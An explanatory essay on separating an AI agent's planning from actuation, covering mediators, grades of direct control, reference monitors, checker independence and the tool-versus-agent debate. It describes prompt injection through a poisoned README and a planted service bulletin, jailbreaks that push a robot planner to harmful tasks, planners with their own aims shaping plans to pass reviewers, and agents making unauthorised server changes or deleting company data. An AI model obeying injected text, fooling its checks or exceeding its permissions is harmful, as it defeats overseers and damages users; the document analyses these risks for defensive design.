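# Separating planning from actuation in AI systems

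## What planning, actuation and direct control mean

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as fetching a web page, moving a file, sending an email or driving a robot down a corridor. In most agents today, a large language model does the planning. This is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can turn a request in plain words into a list of steps. Something else, such as a mail server, a payment service or a set of wheels, has to carry out the steps. Separating planning from actuation means placing a component or a person between the two that can block a step. The alternative is to connect the model's output directly to the mail server or the wheels, so that whatever the model outputs is carried out.

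People disagree about how much separation a system needs, because checks take time and money and some catch very little. Inconsistent terminology makes the disagreement worse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, note that earlier writers used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, and they distinguish the two. Agency is roughly what a system has the means to do, and autonomy is how far its designers let it run without a user's involvement. Knowing a system's agency and autonomy is not enough to determine whether anything can stop a particular action after the model produces it and before it takes effect.

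### The parts of a system that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office assistant with access to its user's mailbox and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, and the paper writes the plan as two calls to software tools. `calendar.read` fetches the day's entries, and `email.write` sends a message to the manager's address, with the body left blank until the entries have been fetched.

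The *planner* is the component that decides which actions to take and in what order, here the language model that wrote the two calls. The *executor* carries out the plan by triggering actuators. Here it can be a few lines of ordinary code that make the calls and paste the calendar text into the message. An *actuator* is anything that changes the world outside the planner when triggered. The email function is an actuator, but the calendar function isn't because it only reads the calendar. The calendar function still matters because it brings in text that other people may have written. A *mediator* is a component or person between planner and actuator that can refuse, change or delay an action. The assistant as described has no mediator. It would have one if the user had to look at the finished email and click before it was sent, or if a filter blocked mail to addresses outside the company.

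Robots have the same parts. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a wheeled robot that takes its missions in plain language. A language model plans each mission by choosing from a short list of behaviours such as `goto`, `map_region` and `inspect`. If the order is to inspect an office, the plan might be to map the office and then inspect the desk in it. (A follow-up, *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* by Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025), uses "inspect the desk" as a sample task for this planner.) A validation module then checks that each command has arguments of the right type and that a path to the destination exists in the robot's current map. If a command fails, the model gets the error back and tries again, up to a set number of attempts, after which the system notifies the user. The module can also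 change an action. When the model proposes a spot beyond the mapped area, the module searches for a passable way towards it and ends the trip at the first obstacle. After validation, standard navigation software turns the destination into wheel movements. The model is therefore the planner, the validation module is the mediator, the navigation software is the executor, and the motors are the actuators.

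These are roles, and one component can hold two of them. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide to agents that write a whole plan before acting on it, allows the executor to be anything from a simple loop to a second language-model agent that works out how to do each step. An executor that works out its own steps is also a planner, so any worry about planners applies to it. The guide also describes an optional verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan before the executor starts. The verifier is a mediator. Splitting a system into planner and executor does not by itself block a bad plan, because an executor that faithfully runs whatever it receives is not a mediator. People call the split "separation" with or without a mediator, so it is easy to credit a system that lacks one with the benefits of having it.

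### A test for direct control

A planner has *direct control* of an actuator when its output can change the world through that actuator and nothing in between can block it.

The test applies to each kind of action separately, rather than to the system as a whole. An assistant might add calendar entries freely but need a user to click before it sends each email. It then has direct control of the calendar but not of the mailbox.

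It must also be possible to refuse an action before it takes effect. A log read the next morning does not mediate actions, though it may be well worth keeping.

The refusal must also depend on what the action would do. Any mail program rejects an address without an @ sign, and if rejecting malformed input counted as refusal, no planner would have direct control of anything. The robot's path check meets this requirement because it can reject a well-formed command based on where it would send the robot. By itself, the check on argument types does not meet it.

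Complete mediation, a long-standing principle of computer security, is the opposite of direct control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on guarding stored data, includes it among its design principles for protection mechanisms. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a page of extracts from the paper, quotes the principle as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

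### Five grades between advice and free rein

Most real systems fall between a planner that can only output text and one that can take any action. The grades below classify systems by what separates the plan from the actuator.

| Grade | Between plan and actuator | Schedule assistant | Inspection robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | A person, who carries out the plan | Drafts the email; the user sends it | Suggests a route; an operator drives |
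| 2. Approval | A person, who can refuse before software acts | Sends after the user clicks | Drives after an operator accepts the plan |
| 3. Automatic check | A program that can refuse | Sends if a filter finds nothing wrong with the message | Drives if the plan passes validation |
| 4. Bounded direct control | Nothing, within preset limits | Sends at will from an account that can reach only the manager | Drives at will in a fenced area at walking pace |
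| 5. Unbounded direct control | Nothing | Sends anything to anyone | Goes wherever its motors can take it |

Only grades 4 and 5 are direct control. Advice corresponds closely to what the writer Holden Karnofsky called running an AI in "tool mode" rather than "agent mode". Approval is older than AI. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that a human has an occasion to judge whether the access is needed.

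The border between an automatic check and a preset limit is blurry, since a spending cap is also a program that rejects payments. They differ in how they handle payments below the cap. With a cap of 50 euros, a payment of 40 euros to a swindler goes through unchecked. An automatic check in the sense of grade 3 examines every payment and can reject the one to the swindler.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and counts the car industry's levels of driving automation among the descendants. Feng and colleagues have five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. These scales measure how much the user takes part, which is a different quantity from the one graded here. An agent whose user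 only observes could have a strict automatic checker in front of every actuator, or no checker at all. Its level on Feng and colleagues' scale would be the same either way, but its grade here would be 3 or 5 depending on the checker.

Their main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, still applies to the grade. A developer can confine a very capable model to giving advice, or give a weak one unrestricted access to a production database. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, repeats a 2025 judgement that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. Unbounded direct control is much easier to reach than full autonomy in that sense, because it takes no special ability in the model, only a developer who sets no limits.

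A higher grade also doesn't always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator. This counts as direct control, but it is hard to see how the agent could hurt anyone.

### Hard cases

Google Maps and Waze show a route but don't control traffic lights or drive the car. The driver may ignore any turn, so the apps are grade 1 under the test. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay against the idea that limiting AI to advice makes it safe, objects that people ask for directions in order to follow them, and that drivers become "appendages" of the app. When each driver gets the route that is quickest for that driver alone, all of them can end up slower. In Braess's paradox, the textbook example, a new road makes everyone's journey longer because each driver chooses to take it. Should the apps still be grade 1 if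 every driver obeys?

The driver can refuse, so this is not direct control. It seems best to keep that verdict while admitting that it guarantees little. The test shows only that refusal is possible, so the verdict stays the same even if the mediator never refuses and provides almost no protection. The likelihood of someone refusing a bad plan depends on what they can see, how much time they have, and how often the advice has been right before. A driver can notice that a turn leads into a river, but not that ten thousand other people have just received the same detour. The essay argues that trust makes people check less, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have the same worry about approval, where tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

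A model has direct control if its code runs automatically without validation. The interpreter between the code and the machine is an executor, because it rejects programs only for faults such as a missing bracket. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the language model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before it runs. If the code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted files and network access, the control is bounded.

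Requiring a person to approve code before it runs gives limited protection, because a single approval covers everything the program will ever do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a variant in which a coding agent under an attacker's influence can get a malicious package installed without downloading it. The agent writes a line that imports the package, and the user may install it when the program fails to start. This is formally grade 1 because the human triggers the actuator, but the package still ends up on the machine.

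Suppose a planner runs a warehouse by sending orders to the staff. The workers can refuse, so they are mediators as well as executors, and the planner has no direct control of the shelves. It may well have direct control of the messages, though, and a message to an employee does change the world. How much protection the staff offer depends on the same factors as with the drivers, and also on what happens to them if they refuse. A worker who sees one step out of twenty and could lose the job by questioning it is a weak check. If the company replaces the workers with a second language model that just follows the first one's instructions, it removes that check, even though the planner and executor are still separate components.

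The last case has no visible plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models that plan through a menu of actions with networks that map instructions directly to low-level actuators. A network that turns camera images straight into motor commands both plans and executes, without writing down a plan that anyone could read. The test still applies because it concerns only the output. If a device that can override individual commands sits between the network and the motors, control is mediated; otherwise it is direct. But the mediator must now judge a stream of numbers for joints or wheels instead of a sentence like "go to the kitchen".

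### Three sources of bad action

Suppose the assistant has sent the schedule to the wrong person. The planner may have made an error, such as picking the wrong John Doe from the address book. Someone outside may have manipulated it. Or the planner may have aims that its operators do not share, and may have sent the email to further them. The email looks the same in each case, but the way it gets past a check differs. An error gets through by accident, while an attacker looks for gaps in the checks and can keep trying. A planner with its own aims may also look for gaps, and because it works inside the system, it may learn what the checks are.

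The most common route for manipulation is *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in untrusted data as if its user had given them. It works because the model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as text in the same input, and nothing reliably separates instructions from content. Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant with web access and a command line to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README file telling the AI to download and run a program. When the assistant reads the file, the line enters the model's input, and the next command the assistant issues may be the attacker's. Del Rosario and colleagues explain that agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last are especially exposed, because every result is another chance to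 redirect them. The schedule assistant has the same weakness if a stranger can get text into the calendar.

*Least privilege* means limiting what a component can do if it goes wrong. Jerome Saltzer's 1974 formulation, quoted in slides by Seamons (2017), is that every program and privileged user should work with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". Del Rosario and colleagues apply this to each step of an agent's plan. If the plan is to add up a cost and then email the result, the executor should have only the calculator while it does the sum, so that text it reads during that step cannot make it send email. The planner may need no tools at all. A single tool can also grant more access than the agent needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite the standard `find` command, which searches for files but can also run code on every file it matches. They would give the agent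 a more limited search tool instead.

A design can stop one source of bad actions without stopping others. The inspection robot's path check catches errors such as a planner inventing rooms, but it doesn't protect against a jailbreak, a prompt that a malicious user writes to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A jailbroken planner could send the robot to block an emergency exit, and the check would pass the command because the exit is reachable and `goto` is valid. In their guardrail study, Ravichandran and colleagues gave a version of the same planner harmful tasks like this one. It complied in 1.3% of simulated trials when asked directly, and in 92.3% when the prompts came from RoboPAIR, an automated method for writing jailbreaks.

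Fixing the plan in advance gives different protection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a design in which the plan is fixed and a separate model, which cannot make calls, reads the untrusted text. An injection can then make an answer wrong but cannot add a call to the plan. The schedule still goes to the manager, though it may include a false meeting. If the planner chose the wrong John Doe at the start, the email still goes to him. The design helps even less against a planner with aims of its own, because it prevents anyone from changing the plan that planner wrote.

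Least privilege is less selective, since a missing permission blocks an action whatever the reason behind it, but it doesn't prevent harm that the remaining permissions allow. A person who reads each plan could in principle catch all three, but a planner with aims of its own has a reason to write plans that look good to that person.

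## The argument for keeping the planner away from actuators

### Tool mode and agent mode

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn began debating the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making very powerful AI safe. The record of their exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains an early, simple argument for separating planning from actuation. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can build a computer to work out the consequences of each possible action, they can also have it report the answer instead of acting on it.

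He sketched such a program in a few lines of pseudocode. It builds a scoring function from the user's request. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the best action so far. The last line, `report($leading_action)`, shows the user the best action and its predicted consequences. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would replace that line with one that carries out the action.

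A year later Karnofsky named the two endings in a long critique of the Institute, and a reader reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both kinds of program first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. In *tool mode* the program then summarises the calculation for the user, including other actions that scored well. In *agent mode* it executes A. Programmers can choose either ending when the calculation is a distinct step, as Karnofsky thought it was in most or all modern software. Google Maps scores routes and displays the best one. The question-answering program Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with their scores.

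Karnofsky expected tool mode to have two benefits. A person could review the plan, change the constraints and ask again before anything happened, and the program would have no reason to deceive that person because it was instructed only to calculate and display. The claim about deception depends on how the planner works internally. It fits a program that lists options and scores them, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and which can produce a plan without scoring alternatives. A person can review the plan first however the planner works. With a language model, for example, a developer decides whether anything runs the text it outputs.

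Tallinn objected that if a system can so easily be changed from reporting a plan to carrying it out, someone will make the change. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the reporting system for the next step and then executes it. In his example, the query is which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that connecting a car to Google Maps in this way was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. That reply is less convincing now, because much of today's agent software is a loop that queries a model for the next action and runs the answer, and reasonable people use it to save themselves work. Karnofsky conceded that even a system that only reports would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would help its users get whatever they wanted.

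He didn't want a person to approve every step forever, either. He wrote that a tool could gather more data through a small set of safe actions that its developers had chosen beforehand. The developers could drop particular human reviews once they had seen that the steps worked as intended. In the grades of the previous section, this moves one kind of action at a time from approval to bounded direct control.

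### The argument in five premises

Security engineers arrive at much the same recommendation as Karnofsky without his views on what a tool can want. The argument they share has five premises:

1. Nobody can certify in advance that everything a planner outputs will be safe to carry out.
2. Some bad actions are costly or irreversible.
3. A bad plan does harm only when something carries it out.
4. A component simpler than the planner can recognise enough of the bad actions.
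5. The checking costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five are true of some kind of action, a mediator belongs in front of the actuator that performs it.

The premise about certification is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 why it is so hard to show that a system is secure. Preventing *all* unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a proof would have to cover every possible threat. They added that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, made a similar point about "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a computer to test it. When a team gets in, the owner can fix that flaw. When it doesn't, the owner still can't call the system secure, because another flaw may remain. (At the time of the report, every tiger team that Anderson's panel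 knew of had got in.)

When a language model's errors are unintentional, testing it on a thousand ordinary requests gives a fair estimate of how often it errs on similar ones. That estimate is of little use for inputs chosen by an attacker, and Dehghantanha concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Even a sound plan may not lead to the intended action. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that an action takes shape in stages, from a request to a plan to a concrete call with an amount and a recipient filled in, so the final action may differ materially from the approved plan. The case against relying on testing is weakest for very simple planners, because a developer can test every option if the planner can only choose among four fixed routines.

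Few people dispute that some actions are damaging or irreversible. Wu and colleagues list transfers of money, changes to infrastructure, disclosure of information and the movement of physical devices. A recent case is an AI agent's deletion of data at the company PocketOS, described in the section on capability bounding. The argument applies only to such actions. For the rest, Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a less demanding option, which is to record reliably that a breach has happened. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its tactical plan may be able to draw up a new one. They warned that computer systems seldom used this approach, because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach. Where discovery is certain and repair is easy, though, a log may replace a mediator.

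Karnofsky relied on the third premise when he told Tallinn that Google Maps doesn't drive your car. Wu and colleagues make the idea more exact with the term *execution boundary*, the last point at which something can still deny an action before it affects the outside world. In these terms, the premise is that no harm happens on the planner's side of the boundary. Tallinn doubted this because the calculation itself might have side effects, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky's critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. A later section covers planners that can do harm through the plan itself.

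### Whether a simpler component can catch enough

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. People usually believe it because checking one proposed step can be easier than planning a whole task. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with a strong language model as planner and a smaller one as checker, using 96 requests for server maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services. Many of the requests were ambiguous about which jobs or services the user meant.

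The strong model, working alone with its tools, changed something it had no authority to change in 15 of the 96 runs. With a reviewer that received only the user's words and the proposed command, this happened in 10 runs, a difference small enough to be chance. When the reviewer also received the planner's stated goal and a quotation from the user that supposedly justified the step, the count fell to 2. Part of that drop came from the system doing less, which weakens the evidence for simple checkers. The system changed anything at all in only 9 runs with this reviewer, compared with 20 with the first.

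Wang and colleagues also tried removing all the planner's tools. It could only submit a short "contract" stating what it wanted done and why, and the smaller model wrote the command. Unauthorised changes again occurred in 10 runs. The planner often picked the wrong objects for an ambiguous phrase, and the smaller model couldn't inspect the server to catch the mistake. The experiment used only one pair of models, and the planner wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so any support it gives the premise is limited to honest mistakes.

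A checker works better when it has a narrow question and its own information. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. In its worked example, a false service bulletin planted among the documents the agent retrieves calls for immediate replacement of a part. The planner requests urgent maintenance and accurately reports the unit's estimated remaining life as 70 cycles. A check on that number alone would pass the request, because 70 is within the range of 42.1 to 97.9 cycles estimated from clean data. The monitor instead determines the urgency independently by comparing both ends of that range with a danger threshold of 25 cycles and a safe threshold of 60. It arrives at "inspect" and detects the mismatch with the planner's "maintain now".

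The monitor catches a manipulated planner with a few lines of arithmetic, but it controls only the urgency, which has three possible values. The planner still chooses the machine, the parts and the technician, and writes the justification that a human will read.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults*, the checker refuses every action that its rules don't permit, so it only has to recognise acceptable actions, not every possible bad one. It refuses more actions this way, but when a missing rule makes it refuse a good one, someone soon complains. A gap in a list of forbidden actions would let a bad action through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

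### Why the checker's independence matters

Whether a checker stops enough of the bad actions depends on its accuracy and on whether its misses are related to the planner's mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and the checker misses 5% of bad actions. If its misses are unrelated to the planner's mistakes, 5 bad actions get through.

Now suppose the checker shares a blind spot with the planner, perhaps because both models have learned the same false fact about a file system. If 50 of the 100 bad actions come from this blind spot, the checker passes all 50. It also misses 5% of the other 50, or 2.5 on average, so about 52 bad actions get through. A developer who had tested the checker only on bad actions outside the blind spot would still believe that it misses 5%.

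If a fraction *s* of *b* bad actions falls in the shared blind spot, and the checker misses a fraction *m* of the rest, the number that passes is *b* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*). The table applies this formula to several imaginary checkers.

| Illustrative checker | Bad actions in shared blind spot | Miss rate on the rest | Bad actions that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and independent | 0 | 5% | 5 |
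| Accurate, large shared blind spot | 50 | 5% | 52.5 |
| Twice as accurate, same blind spot | 50 | 2.5% | 51.25 |
| Accurate, small shared blind spot | 10 | 5% | 14.5 |
| Crude but independent | 0 | 30% | 30 |

Halving the miss rate without changing the blind spot prevents about one bad action, while shrinking the blind spot from 50 to 10 prevents 38. The crude checker misses nearly a third of what it examines, but it still beats the accurate one that has the planner's large blind spot. So independence matters at least as much as accuracy here, and a second checker with the same blind spot would add almost nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder had this in mind with *separation of privilege*, the principle that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people or programs hold the keys, so no single accident or deception can open the lock.

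*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. These results come from test questions, so we can't use them to estimate what share of an agent's bad actions a given checker would pass. They do suggest that a strong model is a poor choice for checking a closely related one, even though such a pair might look best on an accuracy test.

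Model judges also make mistakes that human reviewers don't. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a testing exercise in which models judged records of agents' actions. They misclassified a transfer task that should have counted as malicious. In another case, a judge model detected that an agent had started the task but still labelled the outcome an outright refusal.

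A checker can be made more independent by having it use different information, as well as by making it a different kind of program. The maintenance monitor is independent because it computes urgency from sensor data that the false bulletin can't affect. Wang and colleagues kept tool outputs away from their checker, so text planted in a file could reach it only through what the planner wrote. This also prevented the checker from seeing which server the command would affect. Letting the checker see the server would probably catch more wrong targets, but would also give an attacker a way to reach the checker. That trade-off seems hard to avoid when the checker is itself a language model.

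The 5% is an average over bad actions that nobody selected for their chance of passing, so it no longer applies once an attacker, or a planner with aims of its own, learns which ones pass. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that features that only prevent mistakes may be useful, but that a system with nothing else provides no security.

### What the checking costs

The fifth premise is a comparison, so it can hold for one kind of action and fail for another. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each of the 10,000 checks costs €0.10, or €1,000 in all. The independent checker stops 95 bad actions, so it pays for itself if the average bad action would have done more than about €10.50 of damage. With the large shared blind spot, the checker stops about 48, and the break-even point rises to about €21. The average damage may be below either figure for an assistant that tidies a private photo collection,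 but it is almost certainly above both for one that makes payments.

Wrong refusals also create work. If the checker refuses 1% of the 9,900 good actions, someone has to sort out 99 wrong refusals, which is more than the number of bad actions it stops.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how these safeguards affect speed and task completion. The median run took 25 seconds for the strong model alone, 82 to 96 seconds with a reviewer, and 179 seconds when the planner had to work through contracts. The reviewer that allowed only 2 unauthorised changes also left 87 of 96 runs unfinished. The strong model alone left 77 unfinished, because the requests were ambiguous and the scoring could count a run as incomplete when the model asked the user a question. A reviewer that can only accept or reject a whole command can also block work the user requested. In a separate test,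 the planner's copy of the request contained harmless extra work that the user hadn't asked for. The user's own task got done in 16 of 30 runs with the reviewer, which often had to reject the requested work along with the extra, and in 27 of 30 with contracts, where the smaller model could carry out just the authorised part.

Mediation can also save money by allowing a use that would otherwise be too risky. Anderson's panel expected this for the Air Force, which had no computers that could keep users apart and so was paying for separate machines and for security clearances for everyone who shared one. The panel thought secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. A company gets a similar benefit if it is willing to connect an agent to its accounts only through a mediator. People disagree about whether such benefits usually outweigh the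 delay. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known argument that they don't, and the next section covers that side of the dispute.

### The reference monitor

In security engineering, the argument leads to a design rule that the planner should be treated as untrusted and allowed to propose actions but never to release them. The rule goes back to Anderson's panel, which had to work out how people with different clearances could share one Air Force computer when some of them could write and run any program they liked. The panel assumed that one of these users was hostile. It complained that commercial systems had controls only against accidents because their makers had never imagined anything else.

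Its answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and rights such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
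- The system must invoke it every time.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the day, shows why all three requirements matter. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the system didn't always invoke the monitor. The operating system itself didn't qualify as a reference monitor either. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into it, so it wasn't tamper-proof.

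Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, published three years later, generalises the requirement of constant checking. Checks must also work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed.

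Each demand is hard to meet with AI agents. An agent with a mediated payment tool and an unrestricted command line can bypass the tool and pay through the command line. Wu and colleagues therefore stress that their specification can't guarantee complete mediation, which requires every path to the actuator in a particular deployment to pass through the boundary. Prompt injection defeats source identification because the attacker's command arrives with the user's credentials. An "always allow" button is a remembered check, which Wu and colleagues would replace with a single-use permission for one exact action. In their trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produced exactly one payment each time, though they tested a small reference program, not a system in daily use.

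A strict reference monitor is supposed to protect the system whatever the planner outputs, so the model's weights should be outside the *trusted computing base*, the parts whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. Dehghantanha calls a language model's output untrusted but includes the model's weights and standing instructions in the trusted computing base. If a bad model can undermine the system, some of the protection still depends on the model behaving well.

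A language model that reviews another model's commands sits where a reference monitor would. Careful engineers can make it hard to tamper with and impossible to skip, but a reference monitor must also be small enough to analyse completely, and nobody can analyse a language model that way. Wang and colleagues claim as fixed properties only what their ordinary code enforces, such as a logged contract before every call. They present everything that depends on a model's judgement as a measurement of that one model.

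Anderson's monitor could be small because it made a simple check, whether a user had the right to open a file. It didn't check whether opening the file was a good idea so, like least privilege, it doesn't prevent bad actions that are within the planner's rights. Something else has to judge whether a payment of an ordinary amount is going to the right supplier, which is much harder for a small program to do.

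## The argument for letting the planner act directly

A person often has to judge whether an ordinary payment is going to the right supplier. People are slow, and in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that users will therefore prefer systems that act without waiting for a person. In addition to this economic argument against confining AI to advice, he makes one about intelligence. Branwen thinks a system that can choose its own observations and experiments will learn and infer better than one that can't, so an AI that only advises would also give worse advice.

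### Review time and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If one step takes a fraction *f* of the total time and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times as fast, which stays below 1/*f* however large *k* is. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If human oversight takes up half the time of each decision, *f* is 0.5, and improving the program can at most double the speed of the process, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival firm that leaves the person out.

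The same limit applies to agents that use software tools. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls to finish a task and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, for a total of 100 minutes. If the model and its tools need another 20 minutes, review takes up five-sixths of the total time. Even if the model and its tools took no time, the process would be only 1.2 times as fast. The table compares a few arrangements, all with invented numbers.

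| Illustrative arrangement | Agent's time | Review time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all 200 calls | 20 min | 100 min | 120 min |
| The same, with an agent ten times as fast | 2 min | 100 min | 102 min |
| A person reviews only the 20 calls that change something | 20 min | 10 min | 30 min |
| A program checks every call for one second | 20 min | 3.3 min | 23.3 min |
| No review | 20 min | 0 | 20 min |

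Making the agent ten times as fast saves 18 minutes, while dropping the review saves 100. Branwen expects the gain from removing the person to grow as the AI improves, and in this example review takes up 83% of the total time with the slow agent and 98% with the fast one. The 100 minutes of review are also a labour cost, so the agent saves no labour if the reviewer could have done the whole task by hand in 90 minutes.

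Most of the time can be saved without giving the planner direct control, though. If a person reviews only the calls that change something, the total falls to 30 minutes. With an automatic check of one second on every call, it falls to about 23. A rule in ordinary code needs less than a second, but a language model acting as reviewer would probably need more. In the server-maintenance experiment by Wang and colleagues, such reviewers made the median run three to four times as long. At that rate the agent's 20 minutes become 60 to 80, still well below 120. These times don't show whether the automatic check catches as much as a person would, which depends partly on whether the person is still reading the calls by the 150th.

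In trading, even a one-second delay is far too long, so the check has to be something like a maximum order size inside the trading program. Branwen describes the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital as an unsurprising result of the pressure for speed. He writes that no profitable firm in that business could keep many people in the loop, so when a program goes wrong, it is hard for anyone to find the fault and step in before the losses mount. I think this case supports mediators at least as much as it supports direct action, since a limit in the software can act as fast as the program and a person can't.

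Branwen also argues that keeping a person in the loop can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the human's role shrank to picking among suggested moves, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Branwen suggests more tentatively that the same may be true of airline pilots, since human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents.

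The chess example is more convincing than the accident statistics. The statistics leave out flights on which a pilot noticed and corrected a problem, so they can't show whether pilots make flying safer. In chess, anyone can compare the program's results with and without its human partner. But everyone agrees on the goal of chess, and the program already has it. The person who reviews an agent's payments, by contrast, may be the only one who knows which supplier the company meant.

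### What competition can show

Branwen expects pressure towards agents wherever people compete, because people rarely want advice for its own sake. An investor wants the profit from a trade that lasts a few microseconds, and advice would arrive too late. He writes that the US Air Force has had great difficulty hiring enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there are signs the workload is leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. Sometimes the overseers themselves ask for automation, as the operators of Google's data centres did.

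By 2025 the large AI companies were openly promoting agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, collects some of their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft built its developer conference around them, and Google announced agents that learn a task from a single demonstration. The supplement attributes this push to user demand and investor excitement.

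So the economic argument has been a good forecast, but that doesn't make direct control safe, or even worth its risks. A company that removes a check keeps the time it saves, but customers or strangers may bear part of the damage when the agent goes wrong. Its choice is therefore weak evidence that the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Competition can also push companies into removing checks that each of them would keep if its rivals did.

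Branwen's conclusion is about stability. He thinks that a world which relies on everyone using advisory AI won't stay that way, though he allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow or stop the change. A supporter of mediators can accept all of this and conclude that checks have to be cheap, or that the law should require them of every competitor. The pressure still matters for safety, because a mediator that companies switch off protects nobody. (Not everyone accepts the forecast. Branwen's own reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report which argues that AI tools for narrow fields will win out economically.)

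### Acting in order to learn

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are much more informative than others. An image classifier trained on 99 dogs and one cat learns little from another dog. Letting the software request its next picture, a technique called *active learning*, reduces the number of examples it needs. In theory, for some simple problems, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they are chosen at random, but only log(1/ε) if the learner picks them. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 examples versus 10, ignoring constant factors.

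Choosing matters even more when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a dataset of its movements may contain no successful grips. An arm can make progress if it tries its best guess, measures how close it came and adjusts. Branwen finds similar choices at every level of AI, including which parts of an input to process, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design the next network.

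Most of these choices don't trigger an actuator. A network that concentrates its computation on one corner of a picture changes nothing outside the computer, and neither does a training program that selects its next batch of examples. Branwen also cites AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. All of that practice took place on simulated boards, so the program could learn by trial and error without being connected to anything it could damage.

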